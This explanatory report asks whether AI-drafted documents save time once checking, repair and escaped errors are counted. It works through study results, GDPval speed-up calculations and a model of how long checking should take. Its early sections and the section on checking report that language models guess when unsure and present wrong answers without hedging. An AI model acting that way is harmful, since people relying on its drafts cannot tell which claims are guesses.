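# Do AI-Drafted Documents Save Time Once They Are Reviewed?

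## What it means for an AI draft to save time

A language model is a computer program that produces text in response to a written instruction, called a prompt. Developers train it by running an enormous amount of text through a network of adjustable numbers and changing the numbers whenever the network's output is wrong, until it can continue almost any text plausibly. Given a prompt, the model adds one likely piece of a word at a time until the document is complete. Further training, called post-training, steers the model towards answers that people rate well or that a computer can verify. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind.

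Many current models work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. Many also run as agents, with software that lets them search the web, open files and use other programs while they prepare a report. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, they still sometimes produce false statements and can give different results for the same prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the false statements to training and testing that reward guessing. Most tests give no marks for a blank answer, so a model that guesses when unsure outscores one that admits doubt. Whoever receives the draft therefore has to find out which parts are guesses.

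An AI-drafted document goes through six stages. First, someone gathers the material and writes the prompt. The model then generates a draft, and generation time covers only the model's work. Next comes the author's check, in which the person who wrote the prompt verifies the draft before passing it on. If they find a fault, they repair it by correcting the draft by hand, prompting again, or rewriting. Recipient review is the reading, verifying and commenting done by everyone else. Finally, someone uses the document by signing it, filing it or basing a decision on it, and any fault still in it is an escaped error. The baseline for the whole sequence is unaided time, the time a person needs to produce the finished document without AI.

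In practice the stages overlap, and prompting takes time too. *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026) gave students different amounts of access to a language model and tracked how they divided their effort between planning, writing, prompting and editing. Most students with access used the model near the end of the essay, and average writing time rose with greater access. With eight students in each group, the study can't settle much, and students may use a model to write a better essay rather than to finish sooner. Still, the result is a reason to start timing before the prompt is written.

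### Longer than what?

People often complain that AI drafts take longer to review than to write. This matters if "to write" means the time a person would have needed to write the document, but not if it means the time the AI took to generate the draft.

Models generate text so quickly that reviewing a draft nearly always takes longer than generating it, but this doesn't show whether the draft saves time. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials* (Han, Shi and Dai, 2026), a model rewrote fifteen texts about jaw disorders and two clinicians corrected the results. The model took less than ten seconds per text and the clinicians took 5.1 minutes, over thirty times as long. But the same clinicians took 18.5 minutes to rewrite a text by hand, so starting from the model's draft saved them 72% of their time. The clinicians logged their own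 times, and having handled a topic once may have sped up the other task.

An AI draft saves its author time only if reviewing it takes less time than writing the document would have, and the evidence on this varies. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, timed nine eye surgeons answering patients' questions about cataract surgery. Writing from scratch took 52.0 seconds an answer on average, and editing a model's draft took 27.9. Most of that saving came from drafts the surgeons left alone, since they changed fewer than one in four. The drafts they did edit by hand took 50.2 seconds, about as long as writing. In another arm, the surgeons could correct a draft only by giving the model instructions, and the answers they corrected that way took 85.3 seconds, clearly longer than writing, though perhaps those questions were harder. The times are also hard to compare because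 the answers differed in length and quality. The surgeons' own answers averaged 90 characters and the edited drafts 335, and other surgeons rated the longer ones more accurate and more complete.

Editing can use up much of the time a useful draft saves. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* examined 248 patient notes that a model had drafted in about 41 minutes total. It estimated that reading the drafts would take 3.1 hours, compared with 13.9 to 17.4 hours to type the final notes by hand, a saving of roughly 80%. But the clinicians also added 18,140 words, which would take another 4.7 to 5.8 hours at the same assumed typing speeds. Including that time reduces the saving to a bit under half. These reading and typing times were estimated rather than measured, and typing is only part of composing a note.

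The complaint can also mean that an AI draft takes longer to review than a human's draft of the same document would. This is the comparison readers care about, because colleagues and supervisors review human work too, but it has the least evidence. The best-known measurement of review time is in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test by the AI company OpenAI on professional tasks such as reports and spreadsheets. Experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a model's work on tasks that take 404 minutes by hand, and review time of that size limits the speed-up however fast the model is. The researchers did not time the review of a human's version, though they point out that such review is common. The full 109 minutes therefore count against the AI, even though reviewing a human's draft would have taken some of that time anyway.

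An AI draft may be harder to review than a human one. AMWA Northern California's *The Verification Bottleneck*, an account of a 2026 conference talk by Joshua Kim to medical writers, describes reviewers who have to rebuild the whole context of a long document because no one on the team wrote it. Kim also argued that human writers hedge when they are unsure, and that reviewers have learned to check the hedged passages first. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) give this some support in *Wrong with Confidence*. They found no hedge in 75.3% of the wrong answers that five openly downloadable models gave to short factual questions. They did not test how well people's hedges mark people's errors, so their results cover only the AI half of the comparison.

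The difference in reading time between AI and human-written text looks small. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) used a program trained on recordings of readers' eye movements to predict reading times for 496 human-written articles and an AI rewrite of each. The program predicted that the rewrites would take slightly less time to read in total, because they were shorter, but more time per word. No person read the texts for the comparison, and reading a sentence is much less work than finding out whether it is true.

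### The stopwatch and the ledger

In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), independent researcher Solomon Lijo names two ways to measure time saved. The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who tried shaving with two razors at once and saved 44 seconds, but lost two minutes bandaging his throat. On the *stopwatch view*, time saved is the time a task takes without the tool minus the time it takes with it. On the *ledger view*, it is the difference between two whole workflows, each run until somebody uses the output, and the comparison includes the errors that get through.

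Lijo distinguishes finishing sooner from saving time with two imaginary analysts. Both have to produce a single-page brief that draws its numbers from the filings of three companies. Writing it by hand would take an hour and a half, but they start from the same AI draft. One checks it against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six without checking the figures. The second analyst finishes 28 minutes sooner but hasn't saved any time yet, because the two wrong figures are still in the brief and the eventual loss depends on who finds them.

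Figures for drafting time alone are common, partly because they are much easier to collect. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) reported a 97% cut in the time to draft summaries of laboratory and animal studies, which drug companies need before they can test a drug on people. The tool took 3.7 hours on one application and 2.6 on another, and experienced writers estimated that each would take about 100 hours by hand. These times cover only the first draft. The drafts were three to five times too long and left out study details that regulators require, and nobody timed the expert revision they would have needed. Some of the researchers work for the firm that makes the tool. The 97% figure may well be right for drafting, but how much of that saving would remain by submission is unknown.

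Larger estimates have the same gap. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had Claude estimate how long a person would need for each task in a set of conversations, then compared that with how long the person and Claude took together. Anthropic acknowledges that this method cannot count work outside the conversation, including checking whether the output is right. The Decoder reported that in later work, Anthropic's productivity estimate fell by half once it accounted for tasks at which Claude failed. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, used a similar ratio for its own staff's coding and counted as working time only ten-minute windows in which the person had typed a message to the model, so half an hour of silently reading the output would mostly be left out.

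To put the ledger into numbers, Lijo uses two quantities. Let $\bar T_B$ be the average working time without AI and $\bar T_A$ the average with it, and let $p_B$ and $p_A$ be the shares of finished documents in which an independent auditor finds an error. Then

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{\bar T_A}{\bar T_B}, \qquad \delta = p_A - p_B,$$

so $\tau$ is the share of time saved and $\delta$ the increase in escaped errors. If AI is faster and lets through no more errors, there is nothing to argue about. If it is faster and lets through more, the decision turns on the break-even error cost, $\tau \bar T_B / \delta$: how much an escaped error may cost before the time saved on drafting is cancelled. A tool that saves 18 minutes a document and lets through three extra errors per hundred documents breaks even at 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes. If sorting out one such error takes less than ten hours, the tool pays.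 This leaves each reader to supply the price of an error, which seems right, since a wrong figure in a board paper costs more than one in a lunch rota.

These formulas include the time recipients spend reading a document only if an error gets through and has consequences, because Lijo measures time only until the worker hands the document over. This hardly matters for a document with one reader, but it matters a good deal in a case sketched in *You Got Faster. Your Company Didn't*, a post on the software blog Terrible Software. An engineer replaces an afternoon's work on a technical brief with a few minutes of prompting, and a handful of reviewers each get a document several times longer than it should be, with no way to tell which claims the engineer has checked.

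### A memo with four readers

Some made-up figures show how the two counts can differ. Suppose a memo takes 90 minutes to write without AI, and four colleagues then spend 10 minutes each reading it. With AI, the author might spend 30 minutes prompting, checking the draft carefully and fixing it, and produce a memo that colleagues can read just as quickly. Or the author might spend 10 minutes, mostly on the prompt and a glance at the result, and leave each colleague to spend 35 minutes puzzling over the memo and checking its facts.

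| Illustrative minutes | Author | Four readers | Total | Saved, by the author's clock | Saved, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 90 | 40 | 130 | – | – |
| AI, careful check | 30 | 40 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| AI, a glance | 10 | 140 | 150 | 80 | −20 |

The author who only glances at the draft saves the most personal time in the table but has the worst total, though with fewer readers, glancing could still give the best total. If an employer asked only authors how much time AI saves them, this author would truthfully report the biggest gain.

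The row for careful checking generously assumes that a checked AI memo is as quick to read as a human one. The AI memo saves 60 minutes in total, so the saving would disappear if each of the four readers needed 15 extra minutes. The table also assumes that all three memos are equally correct by the time anyone acts on them. If the author only glances at the AI draft and the readers skim it too, the total time in the last row falls sharply, but the errors remain.

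### Hours, dates and money

Working time is the sum of the minutes people spend on a document. Elapsed time runs from the request to the finished document, and most of it is usually waiting. AI can change one without the other. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, studied a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, across 14 emergency departments. Clinicians finalised the AI-assisted notes 3.4 hours earlier for admitted patients and 6.0 hours earlier for discharged ones. However, the clinicians who took up the tool early already finished their notes sooner, and when the researchers compared how users and non-users changed over time, no significant gain remained. Clinicians spent the same time editing the AI-assisted notes, but this measure leaves out the first composition of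 the note, where one would expect a drafting tool to help.

Elapsed time can also stay the same while working time falls, if the delay comes from someone else. Law360's *AI Speeds Up Litigation Tasks But Not Overall Pace Of Cases* (2026) describes lawyers who work faster while the courts keep their usual pace. For example, a brief that is ready on Tuesday instead of Friday still waits for the same hearing.

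Lijo counts money separately from time because the cost of a minute depends on whose minute it is. In the memo example, if the author is a junior analyst and the readers are directors, the glance loses 20 minutes, and the loss is much greater when measured in salaries. The model's fee is another separate item, usually small by comparison.

All of these comparisons assume that somebody would have written the document anyway, but often nobody would have. Law360 quotes Ed Walters of the legal software company Clio, who says that AI makes it easier for people without a lawyer to file lawsuits. Such cases rose to 16.8% of US federal filings in the 2025 fiscal year, from an earlier average of 11%, though AI may not be the only reason. If a person would otherwise have filed nothing, AI saves no drafting time, and the hours the court spends reading the filing are extra work. Similarly, the 70-minute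 memo adds 70 minutes of work in an office that would otherwise have done without one. A method that estimates how long a human would have needed will still show hours of savings for such documents.

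## How much faster a finished document gets

Some experiments measure the time until the document is finished, including the time people spend checking and fixing the draft. The best known is a 2023 online experiment by the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang. They gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases, brief reports and awkward emails, and let a random half use ChatGPT. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the results. People with ChatGPT took about 40% less time and earned grades 18% higher. Lijo, who compared the published trials on time and quality together, counts this as an improvement in both.

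Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a trial the same year with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom worked with GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it finished 25.1% faster and scored 30% to 34% higher for quality. On a task the researchers chose because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants who used it were also faster but were wrong more often.

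These models are now several generations old, and more recent trials show how much depends on the draft. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) had 30 beginners write audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is on screen, for two-minute videos. Each beginner wrote one description from scratch and edited four AI drafts, two weak and two better. The model wrote the weak drafts from a bare instruction to describe the scene. For the better ones, it also received professional guidelines, the video's dialogue and its own descriptions of earlier scenes.

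On easy videos, the beginners took 38.4 minutes to write descriptions from scratch, 30.0 minutes with a weak draft (22% less) and 14.0 minutes with a better one (64% less). Much of the difference between the drafts came from cleaning them up, since the beginners deleted about eleven passages per session from the weak drafts and about one from the better ones. They did not reliably catch subtle inaccuracies in either, so some of the finished descriptions still contained errors. Nobody wrote from scratch for the harder videos, so the time saved there is unknown.

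The other recent trial is tiny, but it reports the time for each stage. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, built a system that drafts damage reports on medical devices and flags details that don't match the source material. One expert witness, whose reports are legally binding in Germany, wrote three reports with it and three without. His writing time halved, his time searching old reports and databases fell by a third, and his final review time doubled. Overall, the reports took him 30% less time.

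The extra review didn't cancel the gain because review was a small part of the work to begin with. If writing time halved and review time doubled, a net saving of 30% is possible only if final review originally took at most about 13% of his time. With the system, it could have grown to 38% of the shorter total. Someone whose job is already mostly checking would gain much less from the same tool and could easily lose time. With six reports from one person, the exact numbers don't mean much, but a shift from writing to reviewing is to be expected.

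The table shows the speed-up for these results and for two clinical trials from the previous section, in which surgeons answered patients' questions and clinicians rewrote patient leaflets. The speed-up is the time without AI divided by the time with it.

| Finished work | Time saved | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Short business texts by professionals, 2023 | 40% | 1.7 times |
| Consulting tasks that suited the model, 2023 | 25% | 1.3 times |
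| Surgeons' answers to patients | 46% | 1.9 times |
| Clinicians' patient leaflets | 72% | 3.6 times |
| Beginners' audio description, weak draft | 22% | 1.3 times |
| Beginners' audio description, better draft | 64% | 2.7 times |
| Damage reports on medical devices | 30% | 1.4 times |

AI drafting gets documents finished faster, often much faster, but none of these gains comes close to the hundredfold speed-ups that companies sometimes advertise.

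### What the quick tasks have in common

Nearly all of these tasks were short. Answering a patient takes a minute, a leaflet takes under twenty minutes, and the longest tasks take hours rather than weeks. The writers also had almost everything they needed in front of them. Nobody had to remember a client's past objections or ask other departments for figures.

In the experiments with grades, a judge also read the work right away, and nobody used it afterward. The press releases never went to a newspaper, for example, so an error that would have surfaced a month later had no consequences for the writer. Most of the writers could have done the task well unaided, so they could tell whether the draft was any good. The exception was the beginners writing audio description, who let inaccuracies through.

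GDPval, OpenAI's test on professional tasks, has much longer tasks and supports part of this pattern. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which cover 44 occupations, and each comes with an expert's finished work. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to compare that work with a model's, with neither labeled. The 220 tasks that OpenAI made public range from half an hour to 100 hours of work. The models did best on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse on longer ones.

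GPT-5 did worse in GDPval when the prompts explained less. The shortened prompts averaged 42% of their original length and left out details such as where in the files to find the data or how to approach the problem. A colleague who knows the project can often fill such gaps from memory, but the model has to guess unless someone takes the time to write everything down. GDPval also excludes tasks that need a lot of unwritten knowledge or conversation between people, as much office work does.

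### Why the saving has a limit

However good the draft is, the person using it has to ask for it, wait for it and check it. Let $H$ be the unaided time, $P$ the time spent on the prompt, $L$ the wait and $V$ the time spent checking. Any repair comes on top, so the total time with AI is at least $P + L + V$, and

$$\text{speed-up} \le \frac{H}{P + L + V}.$$

Lijo notes that this is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that speeding up one part of a job doesn't shorten the rest. Suppose a memo takes 90 minutes by hand, and with AI the author spends five minutes writing the prompt, one minute waiting and 24 minutes checking. The author can then finish at most three times as fast, even if the draft is flawless. A model that generates the memo ten times faster would save the author less than another minute.

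An author can get around the limit by checking less, which raises the possible speed-up but also the risk of errors. The author can also do something else while the model runs, so the wait no longer counts as working time, though the document still isn't finished any sooner.

### From 100 times faster to 1.12

GDPval is the best source for this calculation because it reports every number needed. OpenAI's announcement, which Lijo quotes, described frontier models as "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". The speed figure compares the model's generation time with the expert's unaided time. GPT-5 was 90 times faster, taking about 4.5 minutes to draft work that took experts 404 minutes.

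In an appendix to the GDPval paper, Patwardhan and colleagues work out how long an expert would take to get a usable result from the model. The expert asks for a draft and spends 109 minutes reviewing it. If it is good enough, the job is done, and if not, the expert does the whole task by hand. The researchers assume that a draft is good enough if graders preferred it to the expert's own work, which happened for 39% of GPT-5's drafts. The average time is then

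$$\underbrace{4.5}_{\text{generation}} + \underbrace{109}_{\text{review}} + \underbrace{0.61 \times 404}_{\text{redoing the failures}} \approx 360 \text{ minutes},$$

and 404 / 360 is 1.12. The expert saves about 44 minutes on a task of nearly seven hours.

The expert could also keep asking for new drafts until one passes. Each round takes 113.5 minutes and succeeds 39% of the time, so it takes about 2.6 rounds on average, or 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times faster than working by hand. The cost advantage also shrinks, from 474 times cheaper to 1.18 times with one try and 1.63 times with repeated tries.

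With either method, the expert saves time only if more than 28% of drafts are good enough, since 113.5 is 28% of 404. On these tasks, only 12.5% of drafts from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, were good enough. An expert who tried it once per task would have needed about 15% longer than working by hand, and one who kept trying until a draft was good enough would have needed more than twice as long.

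By the ceiling formula, GPT-5 could make this workflow at most 3.56 times faster (404 / 113.5), because the expert would still spend 4.5 + 109 minutes on each task even if every draft were good enough. Lijo uses this figure, rounded to 3.6, as the upper bound on the real speedup, which assumes that the expert can fix any fault instantly. The lower bound, 1.12, assumes that a failed draft is worthless and the expert has to start again.

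Some evidence suggests it is too pessimistic to assume that a losing draft must be redone from scratch. GPT-5 lost most often because of formatting errors, and many of those are quick to fix. Prompting it to inspect its own pages eliminated the black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs and raised its win rate by five percentage points. Patwardhan and colleagues also had other experts re-examine a sample of the drafts that had lost. The experts rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, 23% better than the human's version, and most of the rest acceptable but weaker.

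If an expert accepted everything except the bad and catastrophic drafts, the acceptance rate would be about 82% instead of 39%, and the work would go about 2.2 times faster. Part of that gain would come from sometimes handing in work weaker than the expert's own. That could be a sensible trade for a routine internal report, but less so where the catastrophic drafts, roughly 3% of the losing ones, could do real harm.

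Even 1.12 seems too high. The researchers multiply the average failure rate by the average task length, but the models fail more on long tasks, which take the longest to redo. If half the tasks took 120 minutes and the model succeeded on 50% of them, while the other half took 688 minutes and it succeeded on 28%, the averages would still be 404 minutes and 39%, but the speed-up would fall from 1.12 to 1.03. These numbers are made up, but using averages overstates the speed-up whenever long tasks fail more often.

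The calculation for repeated tries has a similar problem. It gives every new draft the same 39% chance, but a model that has failed a task once may be bad at that task. Patwardhan and colleagues think their formula is too pessimistic, because the expert can improve the prompt after each failure and will review the next draft faster. Both seem plausible, and nobody has timed experts through repeated tries.

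Even the basic times are uncertain. The experts reported how long their tasks took and may have misremembered, although other professionals checked the figures. A separate table in the paper lists an average of about 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks, and the paper doesn't explain why this differs from 404 minutes. Using the 9.5-hour average, the ceiling would be about 5 and the one-try speed-up about 1.24.

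The 109 minutes came from graders, who had to learn the task from its files and then rank at least two pieces of work. An expert checking a draft of their own task would already know the background and might need less time. But a grader only has to decide which version is better, while someone about to sign a report may need to confirm every figure in it, which could take much longer.

### What newer models change

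Models have improved a lot since GPT-5 came out in 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that the model's drafts won or tied in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. GPT-5's 39% seems to be the same measure. The GDPval paper describes it as the share of drafts rated better than the expert's, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* lists GPT-5 at 38.8% for wins and ties together.

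With 84.9% in the formula and the other times unchanged, one try takes

$$4.5 + 109 + 0.151 \times 404 \approx 175 \text{ minutes},$$

which is 2.3 times faster than working by hand. Repeated tries would make it 3.0 times. An expert would save nearly four hours on an average task with one try, compared with 44 minutes with GPT-5. Someone who tried AI drafting on long tasks in 2025 and gave up has good reason to try again.

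However, most of the time that better drafts could save has already been saved. The expert spends 109 of those 175 minutes on review, and a model whose drafts always passed would only cut the total to 113.5 minutes. Getting below that would require faster review.

The newer models may also take longer to produce a draft. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reports that the model completed GDPval tasks at more than 11 times the speed of experts, compared with 90 times for GPT-5, so a draft could take up to 37 minutes. If GPT-5.5 took that long (OpenAI's announcement doesn't give its time on these tasks), the one-try speed-up would be 1.95 and the ceiling 2.8. An expert who can do other work during those 37 minutes loses much less time.

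It's hard to bring the calculation fully up to date because recent announcements don't include how often a model's draft matches an expert's. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports results on GDPval-AA, a version of the test run by the firm Artificial Analysis, as Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. These ratings alone don't give that figure. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that family, is rated about 250 points above GPT-5.5. If Elo works here as it does in chess, graders would prefer Sol's draft to GPT-5.5's about four times out of five.

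The acceptance rate for the strongest models is probably above 85%, but newer models don't always score higher. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for its later model GPT-6 Astra. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it, the model scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be partly because it took fewer steps per task (24 against 45). Even a perfect score would not raise the limit on how much time AI drafting can save.

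### Counting the review of human work

The comparisons so far treat an expert's own work as finished once it is written, because Patwardhan and colleagues did not time the review of human work. How much this matters depends on whether checking the AI draft replaces that review or is done in addition to it.

The speed-up is larger for a manager who would otherwise give the task to an expert and review the result. With AI, the manager reviews the model's draft and passes the task to the expert only if the draft fails. Assuming for simplicity that reviewing the expert's work also takes 109 minutes, the task takes 404 + 109 = 513 minutes without AI. With GPT-5, it takes 113.5 minutes plus a 61% chance of another 513, or about 426 on average, so the speed-up rises from 1.12 to 1.20. With GPT-5.5, it rises from 2.3 to 2.7, and the maximum speed-up, if every draft passed, rises from 3.6 to 4.5.

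Sometimes an expert prompts the model, checks the draft, and sends it to the same supervisor who would have read a human version. The supervisor's 109 minutes then count in both workflows, and the expert's check is extra. GPT-5's speed-up falls to 1.09 and GPT-5.5's to 1.8, with a ceiling of 2.3. In this case, leaving out the supervisor overstated the speed-up, because adding the same time to both workflows lowers the ratio between them. The minutes saved are the same as before.

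The table compares these cases and includes a row for prompting time, which the GDPval formula leaves out because the task's author had already written a full request. Leaving it out is fair when a manager delegates a task, since the manager would have to brief a human expert too. But people who use AI for their own work have to write down things they would otherwise just know. Half an hour seems a reasonable guess for how long that takes on a task that takes most of a day.

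| Speed-up with one try per task | GPT-5 (39% accepted) | GPT-5.5 (84.9% accepted) | Ceiling (every draft accepted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval's formula | 1.12 | 2.32 | 3.56 |
| Plus 30 minutes of prompting | 1.04 | 1.98 | 2.82 |
| AI draft's review replaces review of the expert's work | 1.20 | 2.69 | 4.52 |
| Expert checks the AI draft, then a supervisor reviews either version | 1.09 | 1.81 | 2.31 |

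Every row uses GPT-5's generation time and a 109-minute review. A supervisor might need less time to review a familiar colleague's work, or more time to review an AI draft. If reviewing the expert's version took half as long as reviewing the model's, GPT-5.5's figure in the third row would be 2.5 instead of 2.7.

The acceptance rate matters more than any of these choices. GPT-5 saves a little time in every row, and a slightly slower review would wipe out most of that saving. GPT-5.5 cuts the time by roughly half or more in every row, even with two full rounds of checking. Every figure in the table assumes that the reviewer always recognises a bad draft, but the graders on GDPval agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

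## Why checking a draft is slow, and what happens when it is skipped

In the GDPval calculations, every review takes a fixed amount of time, after which the reviewer knows whether the draft is good enough. In practice, reviewers decide how long to spend, and they may misjudge the draft whether they stop after two minutes or two hours. Checking is slow partly because it is hard to find faults in somebody else's text, and partly because some errors are serious enough to justify a long search.

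### Why faults are hard to find

Writers usually know they have finished when the memo covers what it had to cover, but checkers have no such sign. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden*, the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh (2026) points out that checkers don't know whether the draft contains an error, where it might be or what it would look like. If they find nothing in twenty minutes, the draft may be sound, or they may have looked in the wrong places.

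A draft is faster to check when the reviewer knows which parts are doubtful. A manager reading a colleague's report can often skim the parts the colleague knows well and read the rest closely. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), which looks at AI tools in regulated firms, a tool that doesn't indicate its confidence gives the reviewer no basis for skipping any of the draft.

People also remember material better if they produced it themselves. Psychologists call this the generation effect and have traditionally studied it with pairs of words, though one experiment had some students read single words and others fill in their missing letters. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies that found an average effect size of 0.40, or two-fifths of the typical spread in scores. The advantage grows with the delay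 before the test, according to *Generation and the subjective feeling of "aha!" are independently related to learning*. So someone who has read an AI draft carefully may be able to discuss it that afternoon but struggle when a client asks a month later where the forecast came from. Feigh cites research that finds a similar advantage for understanding.

The laboratory figure may overstate the gap for documents. *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry* describes an analysis in which the effect was about half as large when each person only read or only generated words as when everyone did both. One explanation is that people who do both save their attention for the words they have to generate. An author who only reads AI drafts doesn't have to divide attention this way.

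AI drafts are also easy to read, and Feigh notes that people tend to believe text that is easy to read. Sadi and colleagues found that models often present wrong answers without hedging, so the wording gives readers little warning. Judging AI output is hard even when it is a person's only task. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of people judged AI outputs correctly 62.5% of the time, and an AI judge did about as well, at 65.3%.

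### Why rare errors slip through

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a mock baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% made people four times as likely to miss one. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of cases or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Training doesn't eliminate the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites findings that radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when they are rare.

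Eye-tracking studies partly explain why people miss rare targets. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer items in each picture and decide more quickly that nothing is there. Researchers have tried making people search in pairs or answer more slowly. Of seven such attempts by one team, the only one that worked was to mix in bursts in which targets were common and tell people how they had done, and this also produced more false alarms.

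Someone checking a long AI draft is in a similar position to someone looking for a knife in an X-ray, although the tasks differ. If two of a report's 200 figures are wrong, a reader who has found the first 90 correct has reason to speed up. Feigh adds that checking is poorly rewarded because it may show only that nothing was wrong, while writing produces visible progress.

Correcting an error can also create more checking. A corrected sales figure can change a total, a chart and a sentence in the summary, which the checker then has to look at again. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix an error they had found if the fix took more work.

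Checking a draft is harder for someone who couldn't have written it. Adam Stein argues in the opinion essay *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, which credits three AI tools as co-writers, that such a person has no standard to judge the draft by and may never suspect that anything is wrong. Feigh makes a similar point with a study in which an AI's reasoning helped people catch its mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones.

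Feigh uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental energy people spend deciding whether AI output is right. *Verified, not generated* (2026), on AI study materials, uses the similar term "judgement burden" and divides it into how much the output varies in quality (which determines how much checking it needs) and who has to do the checking. *Do Employees Double-Check AI?* (Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana, 2026) notes that research on AI at work has mostly covered whether people adopt and trust the tools, and has paid little attention to whether they verify the output.

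### How long a check should last

Nobody can check forever, so a checker needs some way to decide when to stop. Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* contains a formula for this. It borrows from search theory, which B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s, and treats an error as an object that the checker may or may not find in a given time. The formula uses four quantities:

- $q$, the error rate, is the chance that the draft contains an error that matters.
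- $\kappa$ (the Greek letter kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there.
- $R$ is the time it takes to repair an error after finding it.
- $c$ is the time that an escaped error costs later, whoever has to spend it.

Lijo assumes that a checker who spends $V$ minutes on a draft containing an error has a $1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$ chance of finding it. With $\kappa$ at five minutes, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors, ten minutes finds 86% and fifteen finds 95%. Each extra five minutes finds 63% of the remaining errors, so the gains shrink and the chance never reaches 100%.

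Once the draft has arrived, its expected cost in minutes is

$$V + q\,(1 - e^{-V/\kappa})\,R + q\,e^{-V/\kappa}\,c.$$

This adds up the time spent checking, the repairs to errors the checker finds, and the later cost of errors the checker misses. Another minute of checking always costs one minute. What it saves is the chance that it turns up an error, multiplied by $c - R$, because the checker pays for a repair now and nobody pays the larger cost later. Setting the two equal gives the best checking time:

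$$V^* = \kappa \ln\!\left(\frac{q}{q^\dagger}\right), \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}.$$

If the error rate $q$ is below the threshold $q^\dagger$, even the first minute of checking takes more time than it saves, so the best checking time is zero.

In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to sort out if it escapes, so the threshold is $5 / (600 - 10)$, or about 0.85%. If a draft has a 10% chance of containing an error, the first minute of checking has an 18% chance of finding the error if it exists, or 1.8% overall. Finding it saves 590 minutes, so that first minute saves nearly eleven minutes on average. After twelve minutes, another minute of checking saves slightly less than a minute, so it is no longer worthwhile.

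| Chance that the draft has an error | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Documents used with an error in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | none | 0.5% |

How much checking is worthwhile depends heavily on how much time an escaped error wastes. If it wastes only 15 minutes, the threshold error rate is $5/(15-10)$, or 100%, so no draft is worth checking. If it wastes 100 hours, the threshold falls to 0.08%, and the draft with a 10% error rate is worth checking for 24 minutes.

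### Why a better AI saves time before it prevents errors

The last column of the table shows that finished documents get no more accurate as the AI's error rate falls from 30% to 1%. This is because a sensible checker stops when the chance of a remaining error is too small to justify another minute of checking. That threshold depends on how long errors take to find and how serious they are, not on the quality of the draft, so a better AI only lets the checker stop sooner. Fewer errors escape only when the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point the checker doesn't check at all.

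The checking time saved depends on the ratio between the old and new error rates, so each tenfold reduction saves the same $2.3\kappa$ minutes, or 11.5 in this example. Going from 30% to 3% saves as much as going from 10% to 1%.

If errors were quicker to find and $\kappa$ fell from five minutes to two and a half, escaped errors would halve to 0.42%, and the best check of a draft with a 10% error rate would take 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3.

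The baggage experiment only partly fits Lijo's model. In the model, a sensible checker catches a smaller share of errors as they become rarer, from 97% in the top row to 15% in the fourth, so a higher miss rate for rare errors doesn't prove carelessness. But the model also predicts that the total number of misses will stay level, and in the baggage task it fell by 92%, because targets became fifty times rarer while people became only four times as likely to miss each one. The people in that experiment weren't weighing their minutes against a ten-hour loss, so it is a poor test of the formula, but it is a reason to doubt that the number of escaped errors would stay exactly the same with better AI.

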